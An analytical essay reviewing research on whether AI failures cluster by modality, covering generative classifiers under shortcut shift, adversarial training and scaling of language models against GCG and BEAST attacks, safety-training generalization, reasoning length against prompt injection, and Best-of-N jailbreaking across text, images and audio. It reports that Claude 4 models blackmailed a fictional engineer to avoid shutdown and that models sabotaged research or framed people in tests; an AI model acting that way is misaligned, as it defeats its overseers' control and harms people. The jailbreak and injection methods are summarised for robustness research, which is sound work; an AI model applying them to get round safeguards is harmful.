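Generative training might prevent gradient starvation, because the model has to account for the whole input, including what cows look like, even when grass already identifies most of them. Suppose the model has learned that 95 percent of cow photos show grass and 5 percent show sand, with the reverse for camels, and that a cow-like shape appears in 99 percent of cow photos and 1 percent of camel photos. If the two animals are equally common, and shape and background are independent for each animal, a cow on a beach scores 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 as a cow and 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 as a camel, so the classifier gets it right. A discriminative model that had fully learned both features would give the same answer. Any advantage would therefore come from what the generative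 model learns during training, since applying Bayes' rule doesn't provide one.

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and underlie many image generators. To classify a picture, they added random noise, had the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest prediction error. On the two-class tasks, they used 100 noise samples per label. For text, they trained a language model in the style of Meta's Llama, which predicts each token from the ones before it, and put a special token for the label at the start. To classify a comment, they tried each label and chose the one that made the comment most probable. Both versions need several passes through the network for each input, and Li and colleagues say this currently takes an impractical amount of computation, especially for diffusion.

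They tested the method on four image benchmarks and one text benchmark. The last column below gives worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it gives accuracy at a new hospital.

| Benchmark | Task and shift | Ordinary accuracy, standard → generative | Accuracy under shift, standard → generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird, with misleading backgrounds | 88.8 → 96.8 | 32.2 → 79.4 |
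| CelebA | Blond or not, with few blond men in training | 92.4 → 91.2 | 50.5 → 69.4 |
| Camelyon | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2 → 98.3 | 78.3 → 90.8 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from new years, worst region | 51.1 → 62.8 | 27.5 → 35.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments, grouped by the people mentioned | 90.6 → 79.8 | 53.3 → 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better under distribution shift on all five benchmarks, by 8 to 47 points. Li and colleagues chose every model's settings using only ordinary validation data, so they did not tune the models to the shift.

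The generative classifier's advantage is smaller against methods designed to combat shortcuts. One simple method trains a standard classifier on equal numbers of examples from each class. It reached 68.9 percent on CelebA's worst group, half a point behind the generative classifier, and 58.1 percent on CivilComments. It lowered ordinary accuracy on CivilComments by half a point, compared with 10.8 points for the generative classifier.

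That large loss raises a doubt about the text result. Most comments in CivilComments are harmless. A model that labels more comments as toxic will catch more of the toxic ones, including those in the worst groups, but will also mislabel more harmless ones. Some of the gain could therefore come from a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic rather than from less reliance on shortcuts.

### Was it the objective or the network?

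The comparison changed both the network and the objective. For images, the standard models were convolutional networks, the smallest with 26 million parameters, while the diffusion model had 395 million. Li and colleagues found that larger convolutional networks did no better on Waterbirds, which makes size an unlikely explanation. But the largest they tried has only about 60 million parameters, so their result doesn't rule size out.

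The diffusion models also received each picture through an encoder that other researchers had pretrained on additional images. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, accuracy at the new Camelyon hospital rose from 90.8 to 93.8 percent, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4 to 61.7 percent. They conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect. That is fair across datasets, but on Waterbirds the encoder accounts for nearly 18 points of the 47-point gain over the standard model. Without the encoder, the score of 61.7 percent is still almost double the standard model's.

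The cleanest evidence comes from text, where they trained the same network, with the same number of parameters, under three objectives on CivilComments.

| What the network learned to predict | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the text, p(y\|x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| The text, then the label, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| The text from the label, p(x\|y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |

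The middle row tests whether learning to model text is useful in general, and it made no difference. But moving the label from the end of the text to the start changed worst-group accuracy by 26 points. This is surprising because p(x) p(y|x) and p(y) p(x|y) both equal the joint probability of text and label, so a perfect model would classify identically with the label in either position.

So the objective matters when the network is fixed, but the network matters too. With the same discriminative objective, the Llama-style network reached 35.7 percent on the worst group, while the standard text classifier in the main comparison, a transformer of a different design, reached 53.3 percent. The two classifiers also differed in size and tuning. Still, the 17.6-point gap between them is large compared with the 25.7 points gained by changing the objective. Comparing only the best version of each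 approach would show a gain of 8.1 points.

To find the mechanism, Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each training example changed the model. In the discriminative model, the examples where the shortcut works soon had almost no influence, as gradient starvation predicts. In the generative model, both groups of examples kept a similar influence throughout. This confirms that the generative model keeps learning from the examples where the shortcut works, but it is weaker support than it seems. A generative model can always make a particular comment a little more probable, and learning to do so need not help it classify.

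### When each objective wins

To find out which data favour which objective, Li and colleagues built artificial datasets with labels y = +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut equals yB in 90 percent of examples and −yB in the rest, so B sets how prominent it is.
- About a thousand noise features have nothing to do with the label.

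The generative method was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same spread for both classes. The discriminative method was logistic regression. Both separate the classes with a flat boundary, but they choose that boundary differently.

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone is enough to classify almost every example. The two methods had similar accuracy on ordinary tests, but when the shortcut was misleading, logistic regression did much worse while LDA's accuracy stayed about the same. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test.

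A short calculation helps explain the reversal. With unlimited data, LDA weights each feature in proportion to the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. The core feature's weight is proportional to 1/σ². The shortcut has mean 0.8yB and variance B²(1 − 0.8²) = 0.36B², so its weight is 0.8B/(0.36B²) = 2.22/B. The shortcut's value is B or −B, so it contributes plus or minus 2.22 to the score, however prominent it is. The core feature contributes 1/σ² on average, which is 44 when σ = 0.15 but only 2.8 when σ = 0.6.

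When y = +1 and the shortcut is misleading, LDA misclassifies the example if the core feature is below 2.22σ². This practically never happens at σ = 0.15, but it happens 37 percent of the time at σ = 0.6. Logistic regression with unlimited data would misclassify only 16 percent of such examples at σ = 0.6. LDA gives the shortcut about twice the weight it should, because it assumes the shortcut follows a bell curve when it takes only two values. Generative training therefore favours features that are consistently right, and it loses its advantage when the core feature is unreliable.

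Li and colleagues then compared the two methods on 32 training examples and 1,024 features, varying the shortcut's prominence and the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, the generative method did better on both ordinary and shifted data, because logistic regression, the discriminative method, overfitted the noise. With little noise, the discriminative method did better on both. At intermediate noise levels, the discriminative method did better on ordinary data and the generative method did better on shifted data. The reverse of this last pattern was very rare.

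The real benchmarks can be sorted in the same way. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier was better both with and without distribution shift. On CelebA and CivilComments it was better only under shift, and Camelyon was on the border between the two groups. Li and colleagues assigned these positions after seeing the results, so the sorting describes the results rather than predicting them. They also acknowledge that it is hard to translate prominence and noise into properties of real images or text. The groups don't follow modality, since comments are grouped with celebrity portraits while bird photographs are grouped with satellite images, but this is at most a hint because only one of the datasets is text.

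### Replications, and the missing modalities

In *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025), an independent group, found a similar advantage for a diffusion-based classifier trained on microscope images of blood cells. Under changes such as different imaging conditions, its accuracy was 85.4 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for discriminative models. On ordinary data, it beat both of the group's own discriminative baselines on three of four datasets, by as little as 0.2 points, and lost to one of them on the fourth. The architectures differed here too, so the results support the whole method more than the training objective alone.

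*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up in text, and it complicates the answer. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, in 2,835 runs that varied the method, model size, amount of data and seed. They then deleted random tokens, or replaced them with other random tokens, until a model's score fell by 10 percent. A higher figure below means the model tolerated more noise.

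| 12-layer model | Tokens deleted | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Generative, token by token | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Generative, text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The token-by-token model, the same general type that Li and colleagues used for text, tolerated less noise than the discriminative encoder. The diffusion model tolerated the most, though at six layers the encoder handled replaced tokens slightly better. Kasa and colleagues suggest that diffusion does well because it is trained to recover hidden tokens, a task that resembles the test.

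This doesn't contradict the CivilComments result, since Kasa and colleagues tested random noise, not shortcuts or distribution shift. But it shows that "generative" is too broad a category for predicting failures. One generative method handled the noise better than the discriminative method and another handled it worse, on the same data and with the same number of layers. Failures may depend on whether training prepared the model for the particular disturbance.

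Generative classifiers may also help against adversarial examples. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) summarises earlier work that found them more robust on handwritten digits, an easy dataset, and describes generative image classification as relatively underexplored. Li and colleagues warn that resistance to adversarial examples does not carry over to distribution shift, so the two findings need separate tests.

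Nobody appears to have run the equivalent shortcut experiment on audio or tables. The nearest audio work, *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (2026), trains both kinds of model and includes noise that differs from the training noise, but its models clean up recordings rather than classify them. For tables, Kasa and colleagues note that simple generative classifiers such as LDA have a long history, and they leave modern versions to future work. This gap is important for the question of clustering because the gradient starvation argument implies that the training objective should matter in every modality. So far, researchers have tested that on images and, much less thoroughly, on text.

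### Thirty-six vision models

Another approach is to compare many existing models instead of training new ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 supervised, self-supervised and contrastive image models. The contrastive models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, had learned to match pictures with their captions. The attacks included colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, new backgrounds, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the same objects. The attack success rate was the share of pictures that a model classified correctly before the change and got wrong afterwards.

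On average, attacks succeeded 27.9 percent of the time against contrastive models, 28.4 percent against self-supervised models and 34.3 percent against supervised models. Rates varied widely within each family, and the three ranges overlapped. The attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower on average for a model ten times larger, and 3.2 points lower for one with ten times more training data. These two figures come from separate fits, and larger models usually had more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted size and data together, the effect of size barely changed, at 12.5 points, but the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points.

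The study's abstract lists training objectives among the factors that matter more than raw scale, but in the conclusion Zimmerli and colleagues call the effect of the training method limited. Their list of models supports the conclusion's claim more than the abstract's. The geometric mean size was about 113 million parameters for supervised models, 172 million for self-supervised models and 342 million for contrastive models. Given these sizes and the amounts of data, the joint fit predicts a success rate 7.3 points lower for contrastive than for supervised models. The actual gap was 6.4 points, so size and data can account for all of it. For self-supervised models, the fit predicts a gap of 2.6 points, but the actual gap was 5.9, which leaves about 3 points that could be due to training.

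Even those 3 points have other possible explanations. Four of the 11 self-supervised models are versions of Meta's DINOv2, which was trained on a carefully selected set of 142 million images. The largest version had the lowest success rate of all 36 models, 10.3 percent, where the fit predicts about 20. But Swinv2-L, a supervised model, was further below its predicted rate, with 16.8 percent instead of about 30. Differences within a training family are thus larger than differences between families. Four contrastive models of the same size, trained on different image collections, ranged from 18.5 to 27.1 percent, a wider gap than the one between contrastive and supervised training.

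The abstract's claim about scale is also hard to defend, since model size has the largest measured effect in the study. Its claim about architecture and data quality is better supported, because some models do much better than their size predicts, but the study cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of data quality. The researchers also tested the model families differently. CLIP models classified the pictures by matching them to short captions, without further training, while three of the self-supervised models first received a new final layer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures.

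Most of these attacks would count as distribution shift under the usual definitions. None used a model's gradients to find its weak points, and some were random changes. The results therefore provide little evidence about the small optimised changes that Goodfellow and colleagues studied, where training method has a large and well-documented effect. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as future work.

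They also ran a more controlled experiment and found a much larger effect of training. They trained ResNet-50 for three more passes over ImageNet, with geometric patterns laid over half of the pictures, and kept the architecture the same. Attacks using two patterns whose shapes did not appear in this extra training succeeded 38.7 and 46.8 percent of the time against the original network, and less than 16 percent of the time against every retrained version. The improvement also held for rotated and more opaque patterns, but largely failed to carry over to patterns in new colours.

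## Experiments that change the size and safety training of language models

Among the 36 vision models, size predicted failures better than training method did. Size is easier to isolate in language models, because developers release families of similarly built models in many sizes. When every model takes only text, modality can't explain differences in failure rates, so researchers can measure the effects of other factors, such as size, training and the attack. Text-only experiments can't show whether text models are weaker than image models, or whether the same change in training would help an image model as much.

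### Larger models without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two families of models. The Pythia models they tested range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on far more text, up to 18 trillion tokens.

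The researchers turned these models into classifiers by fine-tuning them on 20,000 examples of each task. Four tasks were to detect spam, to judge whether a film review was positive, to pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and to pick the less harmful of two. Two simpler tasks, used only with Pythia, were to check whether two passwords matched and to say which of two words was longer. Before any attack, even the smallest model did well on most tasks and had 98 percent accuracy on spam.

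All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input and leave the rest unchanged. The simplest tries random strings until one works. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to choose the tokens, and BEAST builds a string without using them. The attack success rate counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack.

On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no apparent difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Size generally had a weaker effect in this family, partly because its models span a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues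 suspect that the family's enormous pretraining set, much of it written by larger models, also weakened the effect.

The success rates can't be used to rank the tasks, because the researchers ran ten rounds of GCG on some tasks and only two on others to keep the rates away from 0 and 100 percent. A better comparison is how quickly success grows with the attacker's compute, the amount of calculation spent on an attack. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the compute, the fitted relationship is

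ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ κᵃ,

where a and b are constants for each model and task. With a = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds of success, and with a = 0.5 it raises them by 41 percent. Under GCG, larger Pythia models generally had a lower a on spam, film reviews and the two chatbot tasks, while size hardly mattered on the password and word-length tasks. Under BEAST, the larger models had the higher a on spam. So even this measure gives no general rule about size, although the data type never changed.

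Size did help consistently in one case. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and each larger model resisted GCG better than the one below it. They think this is because the models had already been through safety training. The models were not scored on quite the same requests, because only requests that a model refused before the attack counted. The smallest model refused only about 56 percent and the largest 98 percent. The smallest was therefore scored on the requests it was most likely to refuse, which should have made it look more resistant, but it still did worst.

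### Adversarial training and the attacker's budget

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. In each round they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary data usually held steady or improved. In the image experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, accuracy began to fall once adversarial training was strong enough to remove the effect of resolution. This might be a real difference between text and images, but the attacks differ too much to tell, because the text attack adds ten tokens and leaves the original message intact, while the image attack can change every pixel and so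 alter all the evidence the model has.

Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they needed more overall. Large and small models improved at similar rates during training, so a large model that started ahead stayed ahead by about the same amount.

The researchers estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate and plotted it against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. If the slope is s and the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker has to multiply the attack compute by 2ˢ to keep the same success rate. The attacker would also have to double it if the slope were 1, but would need only 41 percent more if the slope were 0.5. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so attacks succeed more often when both sides double their compute.

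This is less of a problem for defenders than it sounds, because the defender uses compute on training once, while the attacker uses it on every input. In spam detection, an attack on a single email that used one millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with ten millionths of the pretraining compute cut that to under 10 percent. An attacker then needs more than ten attempts per success on average, which takes more compute than all of the adversarial training. Larger models also shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it, though this extrapolates well beyond the sizes tested.

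The defence also depended on where the attacker's text appeared. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attack strings at the end of the input. When they moved the string to a point 90 percent of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Training against GCG also improved protection against the weaker BEAST attack at every model size.

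### Why size looks more useful in vision

Larger models were more robust in Zimmerli and colleagues' vision study. Howe and colleagues report that earlier vision research found that deeper networks, wider networks and more unlabelled pretraining data all improve robustness, although two studies of scaling concluded that scale alone is not a full solution. Results for text are much less consistent. The difference could be due to the modality, the training or the kind of attack.

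The apparent disagreement is largely between image models trained to resist attacks and text models that were not, so training explains at least some of it. Several of the vision results come from adversarially trained networks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites one with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. It kept 71 percent accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by four brightness steps, compared with 83.9 percent on ordinary images, and beat earlier work by more than 10 points. Size also helps text models when they are trained for robustness, at least in that larger models need fewer examples.

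That can't be the whole explanation, because size also helped Zimmerli and colleagues' models, which they had mostly tested without any such training. For those models, the kind of attack is a more likely explanation. The attacks blurred or recoloured pictures without searching for a model's weak points, whereas GCG searches for them directly. Random strings of text aren't aimed at weak points either, and the effect of size was still unreliable under them. But that attack had 1,280 tries at each input, so its results reflect rare failures and can't be compared directly with results from a single blurred photograph, which reflect typical ones.

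The effect of model size ranged from very large on film reviews to none on word length. There is little reason to attribute this variation to modality, since both tasks use text. Modality could still have some effect of its own. Measuring it would require attacking image and text classifiers across the same range of sizes, with and without adversarial training, and giving the attacker a comparable number of tries.

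### How far safety training reaches

Adversarial training on classifiers is a narrow form of safety training, whereas chatbot developers want good behaviour even in situations they never thought to include in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a case where this failed, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The models were acting as agents with tools such as email, but nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. No attacker was involved, so the blackmail is closer to distribution shift than to a jailbreak, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in what safety training covered.

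Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
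| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the model declining to do wrong in a situation much like the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. Adding reasons lowered it far more. The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

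The tests alone don't distinguish the last two rows, but separate automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour do. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not improve the audit scores, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A released model showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

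The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the choice of advice as a subject. Claude wrote the advice, then revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that revision the rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues also improved results by adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety training, even though the tools were of no use for the task. Safety training was evidently less effective when the format changed, even though the data was still text, and adding some variety of format to the training helped.

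Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a cleaner test of how reasons matter. They first trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained a liking for certain cheeses. The first copy's documents gave affordability as the reason, and the second's gave American origin. Both copies then trained on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred affordable things in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats were again underspecified, because they were compatible with either value, and the researchers deliberately used the earlier documents to steer what each copy learned from them.

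They then used the method on tests of misbehaviour similar to Anthropic's. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68 percent of the time, and Qwen3-32B 54 percent. Fine-tuning on good chats with written-out reasoning, based on a method called deliberative alignment, reduced these rates to 48 and 14 percent. Adding training on explanatory documents before the chats reduced them to 5 and 7 percent. The reasoning-based method alone therefore removed less than a third of the misbehaviour in one model and about three quarters in the other, although both are text models of the same size from the same developer. With much more fine-tuning data, it matched the combined method on Qwen3-32B, and both reduced misbehaviour to nearly zero.

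The effects of reinforcement learning can also carry over widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 percent of a model's usual training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks.

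The same researchers measured how well one alignment score predicts another across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation was only 0.107, so a model's rank on one test is a weak predictor of its rank on another, even when all the tests are text-based and all the models come from one company. A single underlying factor explained 28.2 percent of the variation, more than chance would produce. Failures of this kind therefore cluster only weakly, and grouping them as "safety of text models" does little to help predict them.

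In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Later reports from inside Anthropic are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from working with the company's models, not a controlled result, but it covers newer models than the experiments do. It is compatible with the experiments, which show that some training carries over to existing evaluations, because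 Lindsey is also considering incidents that nobody had planned for, such as models attacking real computer systems.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also change how a model behaves without retraining it, by having a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training. In one group of tests, the model was told to solve arithmetic problems and ignore text that an attacker had written to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it read web pages containing planted instructions. As the models reasoned more, the attack success rate generally fell towards zero. Some attacks also failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because it couldn't work out what the attacker wanted, so their success rate rose with more reasoning before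 it fell.

The important exception was harmful requests that an automated attacker could reword freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. It typically removed the signs of bad intent and asked for general information that might still be useful for harm. The automated judge counted the answers as successes for the attacker, though they may have been within OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues therefore distinguish text tasks with a clear rule, which more reasoning helps the model apply, from text tasks where the rule itself is vague.

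Forty human attackers found longer reasoning harder to beat. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other levels, the prompts worked 36 percent of the time at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest. This comparison favours the highest level, because the prompts tried there had succeeded only at lower levels, while those tried at the lowest level had all succeeded at higher ones.

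The study also tests images, making it a rare case of the same change applied to two modalities. Zaremba and colleagues gave a version of o1 with vision pictures that other researchers had altered, by up to 16 brightness steps per pixel value, to fool Google's Bard chatbot. Accuracy on these pictures rose consistently with more reasoning. It also rose on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain may come from better image recognition in general rather than resistance to attack. The image attack was also much weaker than the text attacks, because the pictures weren't designed to fool o1, while several of the text attacks adapted to the model during the attack. The result suggests that longer reasoning can help with both text and images, but it can't show whether it helps equally.

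Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. They suggest that developers could watch for unusually short reasoning. This sign may be becoming less reliable, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps.

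Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning can protect smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, as long as attackers have no access to the intermediate steps. When attackers did have access, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, probably because a longer chain of steps contains more text in which something harmful can appear. The effect of longer reasoning therefore reversed within a single modality, depending on what attackers could access. Hiding the steps is only a partial remedy, because attackers can sometimes extract them, and a model that uses tools while it reasons may be exposed even if its steps stay hidden.

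## Experiments that give one model text, images and audio

Researchers can compare modalities directly by giving one multimodal model the same request as text, an image and audio. This removes differences in size and in most of the architecture. Training still differs between modalities, so a gap between them can still come from training if developers ran most of the safety training on text.

### One attack budget for six kinds of input

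*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three encoders that turn pictures, sounds and other inputs into points in a shared space. To classify an input, the encoder compares its point with a reference point for each class and picks the most similar. The attacker could change every input value by at most 2/255, which for a picture means two brightness steps. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each encoder lost. A dash means the encoder doesn't accept that kind of input.

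| Input | UniBind | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 95 | 96 | 91 |
| Audio | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| Thermal images | 88 | 78 | 73 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 51 | – | 99 |
| Video (UCF-101) | 73 | – | 99 |
| Event camera, which records changes in brightness | 51 | – | – |
| Point clouds, which describe 3D shapes | 100 | – | – |

The paper's text gives UniBind's thermal loss as 78.13 percent, but that figure matches ImageBind's accuracies, not UniBind's.

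Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs are especially vulnerable, which fits the results for point clouds but not for audio. UniBind got every point cloud wrong, but all three encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy on ImageNet photographs than on audio. The number of classes may explain part of that difference, since a random guess is far more likely to be right with the audio dataset's 50 classes than with ImageNet's 1,000.

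Video gives the clearest evidence against ranking modalities by robustness. On MSR-VTT, UniBind kept 17.0 percent accuracy under attack and LanguageBind kept 0.6 percent. Video was among UniBind's most robust inputs but was LanguageBind's least robust, so UniBind's results don't justify calling video robust in general. The comparison can't isolate a cause because the two encoders differ in several ways, including how their developers aligned the modalities.

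The same budget can also distort different data types by different amounts. Researchers chose limits such as 2/255 for pictures because people hardly notice the change. For a point cloud, the same number is a distance in space, and its effect depends on how large the object is and how finely the points describe it. The total distortion also depends on the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while a cloud of 1,000 points has 3,000 coordinates. If every value moves by 2/255, the total length of the change is 3.0 for the picture and 0.43 for the cloud, so the picture is distorted seven times as much by this measure.

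Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, tried a fairer budget. They altered the features that a model receives from each modality, and limited each change to the same fraction λ of the features' overall size. The modalities still differed in robustness. For a small change, the increase in the model's loss is approximately

λ × (size of the features) × (size of the gradient),

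where the gradient measures how quickly the loss rises as the features change.

The choice of budget can change which modality looks weakest. Suppose speech features have size 2 and gradient 0.5, while text features have size 10 and gradient 0.2. A change of length 1 raises the loss by 0.5 through speech and 0.2 through text, so speech looks weaker. A change of 10 percent of each modality's size raises the loss by 0.1 through speech and 0.2 through text, so text looks weaker. Both budgets are reasonable, so a claim about the weakest modality means little unless it specifies the budget.

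Liao and colleagues also ran an approximate version of the test that makes the same training change in every group. They left UniBind's encoder unchanged and trained a small extra network for each modality on attacked examples. With the training objective they recommend, accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 rose from 0.2 to 98.6 percent on thermal images and from 1.5 to 48.3 percent on audio, but only from 0.3 to 4.7 percent on ImageNet.

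These gains don't tell us whether modality determines how much adversarial training helps, because the defended model scored lower on unaltered thermal images (74.5 percent) than it did under attack. A proper worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. The researchers probably generated the attacks in advance against the original encoder, and the extra network learned to recognise traces of them. An attacker who adapted to the new network might do much better.

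### Thousands of attempts in three modalities

Jailbreak attackers are usually limited by the number of attempts they can make. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that randomly changes a harmful request and keeps submitting new versions until one gets a harmful answer. The changes alter the spelling of typed requests, the appearance of requests written in pictures, and the sound of spoken requests, but leave the meaning recognisable. The researchers used 159 requests and checked by hand every answer that their automated judge flagged as a success.

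The models are from 2024 and developers have since replaced them, but few studies have compared modalities so directly. These are the success rates in percent after up to 7,200 attempts per request:

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 56 | 71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 67 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77 | 33 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92 | 88 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 25 | 59 |
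| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61 | 46 | 71 |

Text was weaker than images in all six models, by 4 to 44 points. Even so, the models differed from each other more than the modalities did. If we split the variation in the text and image columns as we did in the two-by-two example, the model accounts for about 64 percent, modality for 28 percent and their interaction for 8 percent.

Both Gemini models were easier to jailbreak through speech than through text, while GPT-4o was easier to jailbreak through text. The GPT-4o comparison is less controlled because its audio result comes from the separate Realtime version of the model. The Gemini models' greater weakness on audio evidently isn't due to a general property of audio.

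Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee equally strong attacks, any more than 2/255 does. Random misspellings might be a better attack than random fonts. Hughes and colleagues also used the low-resolution setting for pictures sent to the GPT-4o models, which may have made some requests harder to read. A model that can't read a request won't answer it, which lowers the attack's success rate and makes the model look safer than it is.

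The attack seems to depend heavily on luck. Hughes and colleagues resubmitted altered requests that had already worked, keeping the models' usual randomness in word choice. The requests worked again only 30 percent of the time for text, 25 percent for images and 15 percent for audio. The researchers also found no clear link between the kind of change made to a request and its content. This suggests that all three modalities share a weakness, since enough attempts will eventually produce a rare failure.

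### How success grows with the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of attempts N roughly as a power law:

−log(ASR) = a N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants for each model and modality. The exponent b sets how quickly extra attempts pay off. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut −log(ASR) in half. If a is 3, the attack succeeds on 5 percent of requests after one attempt, 47 percent after 100 and 83 percent after 10,000. If a is 6 and b is the same, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach any given rate.

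On a graph with logarithmic scales, b is the slope of the line and a determines its intercept. Slopes were similar for many models but intercepts varied widely, so the models differed mainly in how well they resisted the first few attempts, and less in how much an attacker gained from persistence. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates with average errors of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. They tended to underestimate high final rates.

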